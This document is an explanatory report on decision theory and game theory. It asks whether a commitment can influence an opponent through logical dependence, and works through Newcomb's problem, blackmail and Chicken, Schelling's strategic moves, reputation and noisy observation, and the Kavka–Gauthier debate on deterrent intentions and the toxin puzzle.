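# Can a commitment influence an opponent through logical dependence?

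## What is the question, and what must one know to follow it?

A commitment is anything that settles now what an agent will do later. It can be an outside device such as a contract with penalties, a change in the agent, or only a resolve that the agent will keep. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and they care about commitments because commitments change how those other people act. On the usual account, a commitment does this by changing what the other side believes. The other side learns of the commitment, finds it credible (has reason to expect the agent to go through with it), and adjusts its behavior.

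*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a theory of rational choice that offers another way for a commitment to influence an opponent. Sometimes the opponent acts on a forecast of what the agent will choose. If the forecast is good, the forecast and the choice may both follow from the same decision procedure. Fixing the procedure's output then also fixes the forecast, though no signal passes between the agent and the opponent. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes sense, and much of the disagreement is about what people may treat as depending on their own choices.

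### A blackmail game

A simplified version of a case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper illustrates the question. A blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin both her and her victim if it came out. She first decides whether to threaten him. If she does, he either pays $1,000 or refuses, and if he refuses, the secret comes out.

| What happens | Blackmailer | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | $0 | $0 |
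| Threat, victim pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Threat, victim refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Publishing costs her a million as well, so one might doubt that she would do it. The paper removes this doubt by handing the threat to a computer program that she cannot stop once it is running, and that stops only if the payment is made.

Once threatened, the victim can either pay $1,000 or lose $1 million, so he pays. The blackmailer foresees this, so she threatens him. But if she knows that he would refuse, a threat would cost her $1 million and leaving him alone would cost her nothing, so she leaves him alone. He keeps his $1,000 and never has to refuse.

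If money is all she cares about, a one-in-a-thousand chance that he refuses is just enough to deter her. If she thinks he will pay with probability p, a threat is worth 1,000p − 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars to her on average, which is positive only when p is greater than 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

So the victim would like to be someone who refuses. He can have a conditional intention, which is a resolve to do something if a certain event occurs. Here, he resolves to refuse if the blackmailer threatens him. Oddly, all the value of this resolve lies in what she does before he has acted on it. How does the resolve influence her?

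### Cause, evidence and shared computation

His commitment might influence her through cause and effect. He could tell her that he never pays, make a public pledge, or tie up his money so that he cannot pay. The economist Thomas Schelling made commitments of this kind famous. They work only if news of them reaches her and she believes it.

His refusal might also be merely evidence about what she believes. Suppose she picks her victims by surname and avoids certain families, and stubbornness runs in those families. A man who doesn't know which families she avoids but finds himself refusing has some reason to think that his is one of them. But she has already chosen which families to avoid, so he can't add his own by being stubborn today.

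The remaining possibility is that his choice and her belief both result from the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. The calculators may differ in design and are not connected, but if one displays 7336, the other will too, unless one is faulty. Someone who imagines 6288 + 1048 having a different answer on one calculator should therefore imagine it having that answer on both.

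By contrast, a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo might both be pink by coincidence. If the buyer in Paris had picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours match, but neither depends on the other or on anything they share.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens have each discovered arithmetic for themselves. The displays would still agree, so the match doesn't depend on a common history, even though any two calculators on Earth have one. This report calls such a link logical dependence, meaning that two events are connected because both follow from the output of the same computation. The paper's own term, subjunctive dependence, is wider and includes causal dependence as a special case. For example, if a scribe in Paris copies whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends causally, and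 therefore subjunctively, on the display.

The philosopher John Leslie had described something close to this decades earlier. Leslie (1991) imagined a double in another half of the universe who was bound to throw a stone if Leslie threw one. He called what he did to a bird there by throwing his own stone "quasi-causing", and thought it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done".

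A blackmailer and her victim, unlike twins, want different things and face different choices. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) distinguishes twins, who run the same decision function, from predictors, who act on a forecast of what another agent will choose. A predictor runs her own function and takes the other agent's function as an input. If the blackmailer models her victim well enough, she works out the answer to "what does he do when threatened?", and he may later work out the same answer himself. The paper also compares modelling an opponent to judging him by his reputation. This makes the idea less strange, but it also brings back the ordinary explanation, because a reputation comes from what someone did earlier and would be the same whatever he chose now.

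### Three readings of "if I did this"

Should a person who is deciding what to do count a logical link among the things that matter? That depends on one's decision theory. The main contenders agree on most of the machinery. Each has the agent pick the act with the highest expected utility, an average of how good the possible results are, weighted by how likely they are:

EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × U(a and s)

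Here a is an act, s runs over the possible states of the world, U measures how good it is to do a in state s, and P(s if a) is the probability of s "if I did a". The "if" is needed because an act can change how likely a state is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He overlooks that studying affects his chance of passing.

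The theories differ only in how they read that "if". Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates two of the readings with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much stronger claim. To judge the first sentence, we suppose we have learned that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy and revise our beliefs to fit. For the second, we imagine changing Oswald's decision, keep everything before it the same, and work out what would have happened next.

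Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, given everything the agent knows. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends choosing as if one were setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Kocurek, who favours CDT, describes this output in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* as in effect a "common cause" of the agent's decision and the predictor's forecast. Followers of FDT imagine changing that common cause, whereas followers of CDT imagine changing the decision itself.

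### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The contents are now fixed, and the agent can take either box B alone or both boxes.

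A follower of EDT treats her taking only box B as strong evidence that it contains $1,000,000. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if she takes only box B and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 if she takes both, so she takes only box B.

A follower of CDT reasons from the fact that she cannot change what is in the boxes. Let q be her probability that box B is full. Taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000 in expectation, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. She therefore takes both. Since the predictor could follow the same reasoning, she usually finds box B empty.

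A follower of FDT takes one box and calculates the same expected payoffs as in EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, but for a different reason. The predictor worked out what her decision procedure would output, so if she imagines that procedure choosing two boxes, she must also imagine that the predictor most likely left box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that this doesn't require believing that signals travel back in time.

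Philosophers disagree about this. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, about 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box. Defenders of two boxes have to explain why the people who follow their advice end up poorer, and their usual answer is that the set-up rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they can grant that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, while insisting that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Likewise, in the blackmail case, a follower of CDT can see the value of being a refuser. If he were offered a device that binds him to refuse before the blackmailer has made up her mind, he would buy it. But he denies that he can get the same benefit later, without the device, just by refusing.

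### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does. In the psychological twin version, the players are in separate rooms, reason in the same way, and know that they do.

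Followers of CDT defect, since neither choice causally affects the other, and each leaves with $1,000. Followers of EDT cooperate because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate too. Followers of FDT also cooperate, on the grounds that the same reasoning determines both choices and each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. A good way to predict what someone will do is to watch a replica of him in a replica of his situation, and the other prisoner is a replica of sorts. Even a poor replica is enough for evidential reasoning to favour cooperation. With a million at stake against a thousand, it does so once the agent thinks the replica's choice will match his own more than 50.05% of the time, averaged over the two choices he might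 make. Lewis himself would have defected however alike the two prisoners were, because whether his partner defects does not depend on what he does. But he thought the puzzle belonged to everyday life, where prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common".

### Where EDT and FDT part

EDT and FDT agree about the boxes and about the twin, so one might reasonably ask whether they are the same theory. Critics have long accused EDT of "managing the news", or pursuing good signs instead of good results. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem cannot prove it, because theories such as FDT give the same verdict as EDT there.

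Changing the predictor shows how logical dependence differs from correlation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) holds that copies of one function matter because they give identical results for logical rather than causal reasons. Without such a link, the case for taking one box fails. The paper gives the example of a predictor who goes only by eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. An agent who knows this, and knows that her own eyes are blue, should also take both, because the forecast does not depend on how she decides. If she has never seen her own eyes, and brown-eyed people mostly take one box, then taking one box is evidence that her eyes are brown and so that the money is there. A follower of EDT will therefore take one box, while a follower of FDT will still take both, because her decision procedure did not determine her eye colour.

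The blackmail game also separates the theories, because of its timing. In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without seeing what the predictor did, whereas the blackmail victim chooses after receiving the threat. A follower of EDT already knows by then that he has been threatened, and refusing would only add the news that he is about to lose a million dollars. He therefore pays, as a follower of CDT does. By Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a follower of FDT refuses even then. This verdict, more than anything in Newcomb's problem, would let a mere resolve serve as a commitment.

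### Chicken

Chicken gives both sides the same choice, unlike blackmail, where one side threatens and the other decides whether to give in. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff, and higher is better.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

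A driver does best to swerve if the other is sure to go straight, getting 1 instead of 0, and to go straight if the other is sure to swerve, getting 4 instead of 3. Each driver therefore wants the other to foresee that he won't swerve, much as the victim wants the blackmailer to foresee his refusal. But the blackmailer loses nothing by walking away, while a driver who gives way gets 1 and the other gets 4. That gives each driver a reason to try to commit to going straight, and if both succeed, they crash.

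## How do commitments ordinarily change what an opponent does?

A driver who has privately resolved to go straight gains nothing if the other driver doesn't know about it. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) uses the example of a man buying a house to show how a commitment can influence an opponent who knows about it. The house is worth $20,000 to him and he wants it for $16,000. Telling the seller that he won't pay more is no use if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he signs an enforceable contract with a third party, betting $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller has seen the contract, he can take $16,000 or keep the house.

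The buyer benefits from giving up the freedom to pay more. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called this a strategic move, one that "constrains the other player's choice by affecting his expectations."

### From restriction to response

The tactic has four steps, and it fails if any of them fails. The buyer restricts his own options. The seller then observes this, revises his forecast of what the buyer will do, and makes his best reply to the new forecast.

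Without the restriction, the seller has no reason to change his forecast, because a buyer who can still pay $19,000 probably will. The restriction also has to be hard to undo. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the man who took the bet a small sum to release the buyer. If the man refuses, the seller can sell for $16,000, and the man collects nothing. The buyer is safer if the man is hard to reach, or if the buyer has made bets with many people.

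To see why observation matters, Schelling imagined two people who bargain by post in a culture where a signed offer is absolutely final. Each offer binds its author at once, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter gets there, and then they are stuck with incompatible offers and no sale. Someone whom letters can't reach has an advantage here, provided the other person knows it, since news of a rival commitment cannot deter him from making his own. (What happens when both sides race to commit is a problem in its own right.)

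The opponent must also believe what she sees, and it must shift her forecast enough to change her best choice. In Chicken, let p be the probability that the other driver goes straight. With the payoffs given earlier, swerving has an expected payoff of 3 − 2p and going straight has one of 4 − 4p, so a driver should swerve only if p is above one half. A show of determination that raises p from 10% to 40% doesn't change what she should do. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, attribute this reasoning to Daniel Ellsberg, who called the break-even probability a player's critical risk.

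Finally, the opponent must still have a choice and make it in her own interest. A seller might keep his house out of spite, even when selling would serve him better. A threat of mutual destruction won't work on someone who can't understand it or can't control the people he speaks for. Schelling said that a commitment leaves the other party with the "last clear chance", a phrase from accident law. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves the other driver to prevent the crash, and if she can't stop either, he has made the crash certain.

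### Threats and warnings

The buyer's commitment fixes what he will do, while a threat, in Schelling's terms, fixes how someone will react to what the other side does. The person making a threat says he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If he would want to do it anyway, Schelling called the statement a warning, and the only difficulty is convincing the other side that it is true. Telling a trespasser "I will call the police" is usually a warning, while "I will shoot" is usually a threat.

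By this definition the victim's resolve never to pay is a threat, because he would rather pay once the blackmailer has threatened him. The blackmailer would also rather not carry out her threat, since publishing the secret would cost her a million dollars. Schelling's example of such a threat is a man who says he will blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion knows the man won't do it unless he has somehow left himself no choice.

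### Solving the blackmail game

Game theorists solve games of this kind by backward induction. They start with the last decision, work out what the player would do there, and treat that as known when they turn to the decision before it.

Suppose the blackmailer has no machine and must decide whether to publish after the victim refuses. Publishing would cost her $1,000,000 and keeping quiet would cost nothing, so she would keep quiet. The victim foresees this and refuses, so her threat earns her nothing. With the machine, she no longer makes that decision, and the victim's choice comes last. He will pay, for the reason already given, so she threatens him.

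Suppose the victim can act before the blackmailer does. For $100, he can hand his money to a trustee who will never release it to a blackmailer, and he can make sure she knows. If he does, a threat would cost her $1,000,000, so she leaves him alone. If he doesn't, she threatens him and he pays $1,000. He therefore hires the trustee, as he would for any fee below $1,000.

Why should he need a trustee at all? He might simply plan to refuse, and the usual test of a plan in game theory does not rule this out. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody could do better by changing only his own. If each player chooses a complete plan at the start, the blackmail game looks like this, with the blackmailer's payoff first:

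| | Victim's plan: pay if threatened | Victim's plan: refuse if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| **Threaten** | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |
| **Leave alone** | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, she threatens and he pays. In another, she leaves him alone and he plans to refuse. She has no reason to threaten a man who would refuse, and he loses nothing by planning to refuse because she never threatens him.

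The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test to exclude equilibria like the second. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* explains that the test requires players to choose rationally at every decision point, including those they might never face. An equilibrium that passes is called subgame perfect, where a subgame is the rest of the game from some decision point onwards. The victim's plan to refuse fails because, in the subgame that follows her threat, he would lose $999,000 more by refusing than by paying. With the trustee in place, he has no decision to make there, so the test no longer excludes the equilibrium in which she leaves him alone.

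Subgame perfection defines a credible threat precisely, as one that the person who makes it would choose to carry out if the time came, or could no longer avoid carrying out. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces Selten's interest in the problem to Schelling's book. Game theorists of the 1950s often reduced a game to a table of complete plans like the one above, which doesn't show who moves first or who knows what.

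A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) hopes to reach the equilibrium in which his opponent leaves him alone, and to do so without paying for a trustee. Under Selten's test, a rational victim can't do this. The philosophers Gregory Kavka and David Gauthier later argued over whether a rational person could even intend to refuse.

Schelling also considered how a person can resist a threat. A police officer who writes a car's number on a numbered ticket before he speaks to the driver can no longer be swayed by the driver's threats. A kidnapper cannot collect a ransom from relatives he cannot reach. A man might also pretend to be too obstinate to heed a threat, though Schelling thought that real obstinacy might work better because it is more convincing. But the other side has to learn of the obstinacy before making a binding threat. After that, obstinacy only ensures that both sides lose.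 The blackmail victim whom Yudkowsky and Soares advise to refuse is in this position, because the threat has been made and the machine is running.

### Reputation

A blackmailer might learn that a man is obstinate by looking at how he has treated other blackmailers. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

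Backward induction conflicts with the common-sense view that refusing one blackmailer deters the next. Suppose that a victim will face ten blackmailers in turn, each of whom knows what happened to the earlier ones. He will pay the tenth, because there are no later blackmailers to deter. So refusing the ninth would not deter the tenth, and he may as well pay the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier blackmailer, back to the first. Selten found this conclusion hard to believe and called his own version, about a chain of shops facing local competitors, the chain-store paradox.

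In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little uncertainty about what kind of person one is facing can stop the unravelling. Smaller stakes make the idea easier to follow, so suppose the payment is still $1,000 but exposure would cost the victim $1,500 and the blackmailer $1,000. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000 if he refuses, so she threatens him only if she thinks the chance of refusal is below one half. Suppose also that one man in ten is stubborn and always refuses, while the rest are ordinary and care only about money.

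If there is just one blackmailer, ordinary men pay, so the chance of refusal is only 10% and she makes her threat. If there are two, an ordinary man has a reason to refuse the first. Refusing costs him $500 more than paying, but it may persuade the second that he is stubborn and save him $1,000. This wouldn't work if all ordinary men refused, because the second blackmailer would learn nothing from a refusal and would threaten them anyway. But if they all paid the first, a refusal would prove that a man was stubborn, so every ordinary man would want to refuse.

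In equilibrium an ordinary man refuses the first blackmailer one time in nine. The second then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how likely it is that a man who refused is stubborn:

P(stubborn if he refused) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9) = 0.5

She is indifferent at one half and threatens him half the time. This saves an ordinary man an average of $500, exactly what the refusal cost him.

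The first of the two blackmailers now faces a 20% chance of refusal, counting both stubborn men and their imitators, and she still makes her threat. But a reputation is worth more when more blackmailers are waiting, so more ordinary men imitate the stubborn ones. The first blackmailer's chance of being refused rises to 40% with three in line and 80% with four, and at 80% she makes no threat. With ten in line, she makes no threat even if only one man in a thousand is stubborn.

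The possibility that a man is committed can therefore protect him even when he isn't. This protection requires a blackmailer to know how he treated earlier ones, and it also depends on the stakes. In the original game, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying, so an uncommitted man would need to deter at least 999 later blackmailers to make refusing worthwhile.

### What if the opponent sees the commitment imperfectly?

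Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight chance of error in how the other side observes a commitment can remove the whole advantage of committing first.

*An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) gives a version small enough to work through by hand. Two firms sell the same product. The leader chooses a large or medium output, and the follower chooses a small or medium one. The leader's payoff is listed first.

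| | Follower: small | Follower: medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: large** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader: medium** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader chooses medium, which earns it 1 more whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is medium, and each gets 1. If the follower sees the leader's choice before making its own, the leader does better to choose large, because the follower then replies with small and the leader gets 2.

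Now suppose that the follower gets a report of the leader's choice, and that one report in a hundred is wrong. If the leader were certain to choose large, the follower would know this beforehand, so it would treat any report of "medium" as an error and choose small regardless. But then the leader could switch to medium and earn 3. In the only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither firm randomises, both choose medium and the leader earns 1 again. The same argument would work if one report in a million were wrong.

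So the commitment influences the follower only through the report, and the follower has reason to respond to the report only if it is not already sure what the leader has done. The argument also assumes that the leader can switch to medium without changing what the follower expected. That assumption is natural if the follower's expectation did not come from working through the leader's own reasoning. If it did, a proponent of FDT would reject the assumption, because the follower would already have expected the leader to switch if the leader would in fact do so.

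The blackmail victim has a similar problem if his trustee charges a fee. If the blackmailer were certain that he had hired the trustee, she would leave him alone whatever she heard, and he could save the $100 fee by not hiring one. Errors also endanger him more directly. Suppose she threatens him whenever she hears that he has no trustee, and one report in a hundred is wrong. With a trustee, he has a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, which is an average loss of $10,000. Without one, he has a 99% chance of losing $1,000, which is an average loss of $990. Even a free trustee is worth having only if fewer than one report in 1,001 is wrong.

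Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of the example with two firms, the leader chooses large 99% of the time and medium 1% of the time. A report of "medium" is then equally likely to be a true report of the rare choice or a false report of the usual one. The follower is indifferent between small and medium after that report, and chooses small about 49% of the time and medium about 51%. After a report of "large" it always chooses small. The follower has a reason to heed the report because it is slightly unsure what the leader will do. The leader gets about 1.99, almost as much as it would get if the follower saw its choice perfectly.

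Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, notes that Bagwell knew of such an equilibrium, and calculates that it exists in Bagwell's example as long as the report is right at least three times in four. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, similarly found that in games with many players and typical payoffs, small noise leaves at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game nearly unchanged.

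The disagreement is about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory for choosing among equilibria selects the one in which the leader nearly always commits. But Oechssler and Schlag modelled populations of players who gradually learn or imitate what works, and under most of the processes they studied, play could settle on both firms choosing medium. Often that was the only outcome it could settle on.

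Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure. The leader earned 4.80 marks from a successful commitment and 3.20 marks without one. They assigned 40 students to each of three versions, half as leaders and half as followers, and each student played five rounds against a new opponent each time. In the noisy versions, the leader hid a written choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the report on the outside would be true. Another 22 students played ten rounds with the higher level of noise.

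| Chance of a false report | Leaders who committed, first round | Leaders who committed, last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction did fairly well at the start when the noise was high, and badly after that. Most followers took the report at face value. Over all the noisy rounds, followers received 212 reports that the leader had committed, and only 16 times did they reply as if the leader had not. Leaders learned this and committed more often. (Without noise, the number of leaders who committed fell slightly, which Huck and Müller put down partly to boredom.)

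The results fit van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium but don't establish that people were playing it. That equilibrium requires followers to randomise in a particular way after a report that the leader has not committed, and the later rounds had too few such reports to test properly whether they did. Perhaps the followers were just trusting. *The Fragility of Commitment* lends some support to this possibility by studying a related problem, in which the follower must pay a little to see what the leader has done. It shows that fully rational players then behave as if the leader's choice were invisible, but that commitment regains its value if players are less than perfectly rational.

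### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Many of the strategists who worked on nuclear deterrence during the Cold War treated nuclear war as the worst outcome for both sides and used Chicken as their model. According to Zagare and Kilgour, this led to the advice to make the opponent believe that one could not back down.

Zagare thinks that the Chicken model cannot explain the peace it was meant to explain. If both sides hold back, either could do better by pressing ahead, so mutual restraint is not a Nash equilibrium. To get deterrence out of the model, theorists had to assume that each side was rational when the other threatened it, but irrational enough to carry out its own threat of mutual destruction. This objection applies less to Schelling than to some of his successors, because he insisted that a threat is ineffective unless the person making it can bind himself or change his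 incentives. But it does apply to anyone who relies on the threat without including a way to do either.

In Zagare's alternative, a threat is credible only if the player would prefer to carry it out, and capable only if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than the status quo. Players' preferences can differ. In one of his games, a challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or fights.

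Suppose that both sides regard a fight as the worst outcome. The challenger would back down if the defender resisted, so the defender would resist. The challenger therefore makes no demand, and deterrence succeeds even though the defender would rather concede than fight. Now suppose that the defender's preferences stay the same, but the challenger prefers a fight to the humiliation of backing down. The challenger would fight if the defender resisted, so the defender would concede. The challenger therefore makes its demand.

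Zagare concludes that states should keep enough force to hurt an attacker, but not so much that nobody believes they would use it. As evidence he cites Vesna Danilovic's 2002 study of states that tried to protect their allies. Danilovic found that a state's interests in the region predicted the outcome much better than its bargaining tactics did. This is evidence against relying on displays of resolve, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of irreversible commitments, because states seldom manage to make them.

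By Zagare's standard, the blackmail victim's refusal would hurt the blackmailer, but it isn't credible, because the victim would rather pay than face ruin. He could make it credible by coming to truly prefer ruin to paying, but resolving to refuse without changing his preferences would not be enough.

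## Can an intention alone serve as a commitment?

Suppose the blackmail victim has no trustee and no reputation, and simply decides to refuse. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, examined this kind of resolve by imagining a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because the enemy would learn of it through leaks or spies. But if the enemy attacked anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, which Kavka took to be a conclusive reason against it.

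Kavka concluded that the nation would be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out. People normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, since that is usually all that matters about it. But this intention also has "autonomous effects", which occur whether or not anyone acts on it. The chief one is that the enemy doesn't attack. So a leader can want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate, and he won't retaliate if the intention deters the attack.

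Kavka was writing about morality, but self-interest produces the same puzzle. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) separated the moral and self-interested versions and noted that they coincide when a person's ends are good and the stakes are high. The blackmail victim faces the self-interested version. His resolve to refuse would save him $1,000 if the blackmailer knew of it, but acting on it would cost him $999,000 more than paying.

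Kavka thought that a rational person could not have such an intention. A leader who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating can pledge to do it, but that is only trying to form the intention. To succeed, he would have to become either less than fully rational, by being ready to act against his own view of the reasons, or less than fully moral, by no longer seeing them as conclusive. He might bring this about through a course of re-education that left him vengeful. Strategists had already considered handing retaliation over to a machine or a zealous subordinate, and Kavka added that a person could hand it over to his own altered future self. But altering oneself in advance is a commitment of the ordinary kind, and it takes more than making up one's mind.

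### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents a case without the enemy or the moral stakes. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect at midnight whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her bank account by ten the next morning, hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she will then be free to change her mind.

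She can't intend to drink tonight while planning to change her mind tomorrow, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. The billionaire's terms forbid outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or signing a contract that would then give everything she owns to a political party she dislikes. They also forbid hypnosis and deliberate forgetting, so she has only a plain intention to rely on.

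Kavka argued that she can't form the intention. On his view, intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. She knows at midnight that by the afternoon the money will either be in the bank or not, and that drinking will then only make her ill for a day. The money gives her a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so she has nothing to base the intention on. Similarly, a large reward for believing that the moon is hollow would make someone want to believe it, but wouldn't be evidence that it is.

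Kavka allowed an exception for a person who takes pride in never breaking a promise to herself. She could promise herself to drink the toxin, and would then have a reason to drink it. The argument therefore applies to people who care only about the money and the illness. A blackmail victim with enough of this pride could sincerely resolve to refuse, but only because he would prefer ruin to breaking a promise to himself.

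The puzzle also works with an imperfect scanner. Wapner (2024) replaces it with a fallible lie detector and reports estimates that real ones correctly identify both true and false statements 70% to 80% of the time. At 75% accuracy, someone who sincerely said she would drink would have a 75% chance of the million and a liar would have a 25% chance, so the intention would still be worth half a million dollars on average.

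### From a rational intention to a rational act

David Gauthier's *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) argues that if it is rational to adopt an intention, knowing what it might require, then it is rational to act on it when the occasion comes. Gauthier reasoned from the intention to the act, and rejected the step from "no reason to act" to "no rational intention".

Suppose that a victim's resolve to refuse would deter the blackmailer 99.95% of the time, and that without it she would certainly threaten him and he would pay $1,000. With the resolve he loses only $500 on average, so he is better off adopting it. On Gauthier's 1984 view, if she threatens him anyway, he should refuse and lose $1 million. This would also remove Kavka's obstacle, because a rational man can intend to refuse if refusing would be rational.

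Lewis agreed with nearly everything in Gauthier's paper except the argument that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis replied that he was judging two different actions: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." Forming the intention may be right and retaliating wrong, even though forming the intention may cause the retaliation if deterrence fails.

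Lewis also raised a difficulty for his own side. An intention seems to be made up of beliefs and desires, so to give himself the intention to refuse, the victim would have to give himself a desire that refusing would satisfy. Refusing would then seem rational. Lewis answered that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy the new desire but defeat most of the victim's others.

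Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, reads Gauthier's early argument as an appeal to integrity over time. If an agent rationally forms an intention and then carries it out without having changed, it seems odd to call her irrational when she acts. Kroon replies that someone who normally rejects vicious and useless acts has already put her integrity in doubt by resolving to commit one. But he also disagrees with Kavka, and defends the view that a fully rational person can form the intention while knowing that the act would be irrational.

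Much of this dispute is about what would stop the victim from changing his mind. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) compared a nation that intends to retaliate with one that has built a machine to do it automatically. He thought that, for someone who judges policies by their consequences, the only difference is that the nation with the machine can't reconsider. That makes an attack less likely and retaliation more certain if an attack comes. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only when precommitments ensure that the threat will be carried out. If they are right, the victim who multiplied $1,000,000 by one chance in 2,000 assumed he had a device like the machine, but he had only his resolve.

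### Gauthier changes his mind about threats

Ten years later Gauthier gave up his defence of deterrence, though he still thought it rational to drink the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) proposed a new test, in which someone deciding whether to keep a commitment compares how he will fare if he keeps it with how he would have fared if he had never made one. If keeping it is at least as good, he should keep it, even if breaking it would now be better still. If keeping it is worse, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and he should do whatever is best from here on.

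One of Gauthier's examples, adapted from David Hume, concerns two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each does better if they harvest both crops together. The first farmer wants help now and can offer only an assurance that he will help later, but he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by keeping his word. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. The table compares this case with the other two.

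| | Keeps the commitment | Breaks it | Had never made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxin** | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| **Harvest** | Gets help and returns it | Gets help for nothing | Harvests alone |
| **Blackmail, once threatened** | Loses $1,000,000 | Loses $1,000 | Loses $1,000 |

The farmer and the toxin drinker pass the test because, although both would rather break their commitments, both are better off keeping them than if they had never made them. The blackmail victim fails because he has to act on his resolve only if it hasn't deterred the blackmailer, and by then he would have been better off without it. A rational person can foresee this, so he can't sincerely form the resolve.

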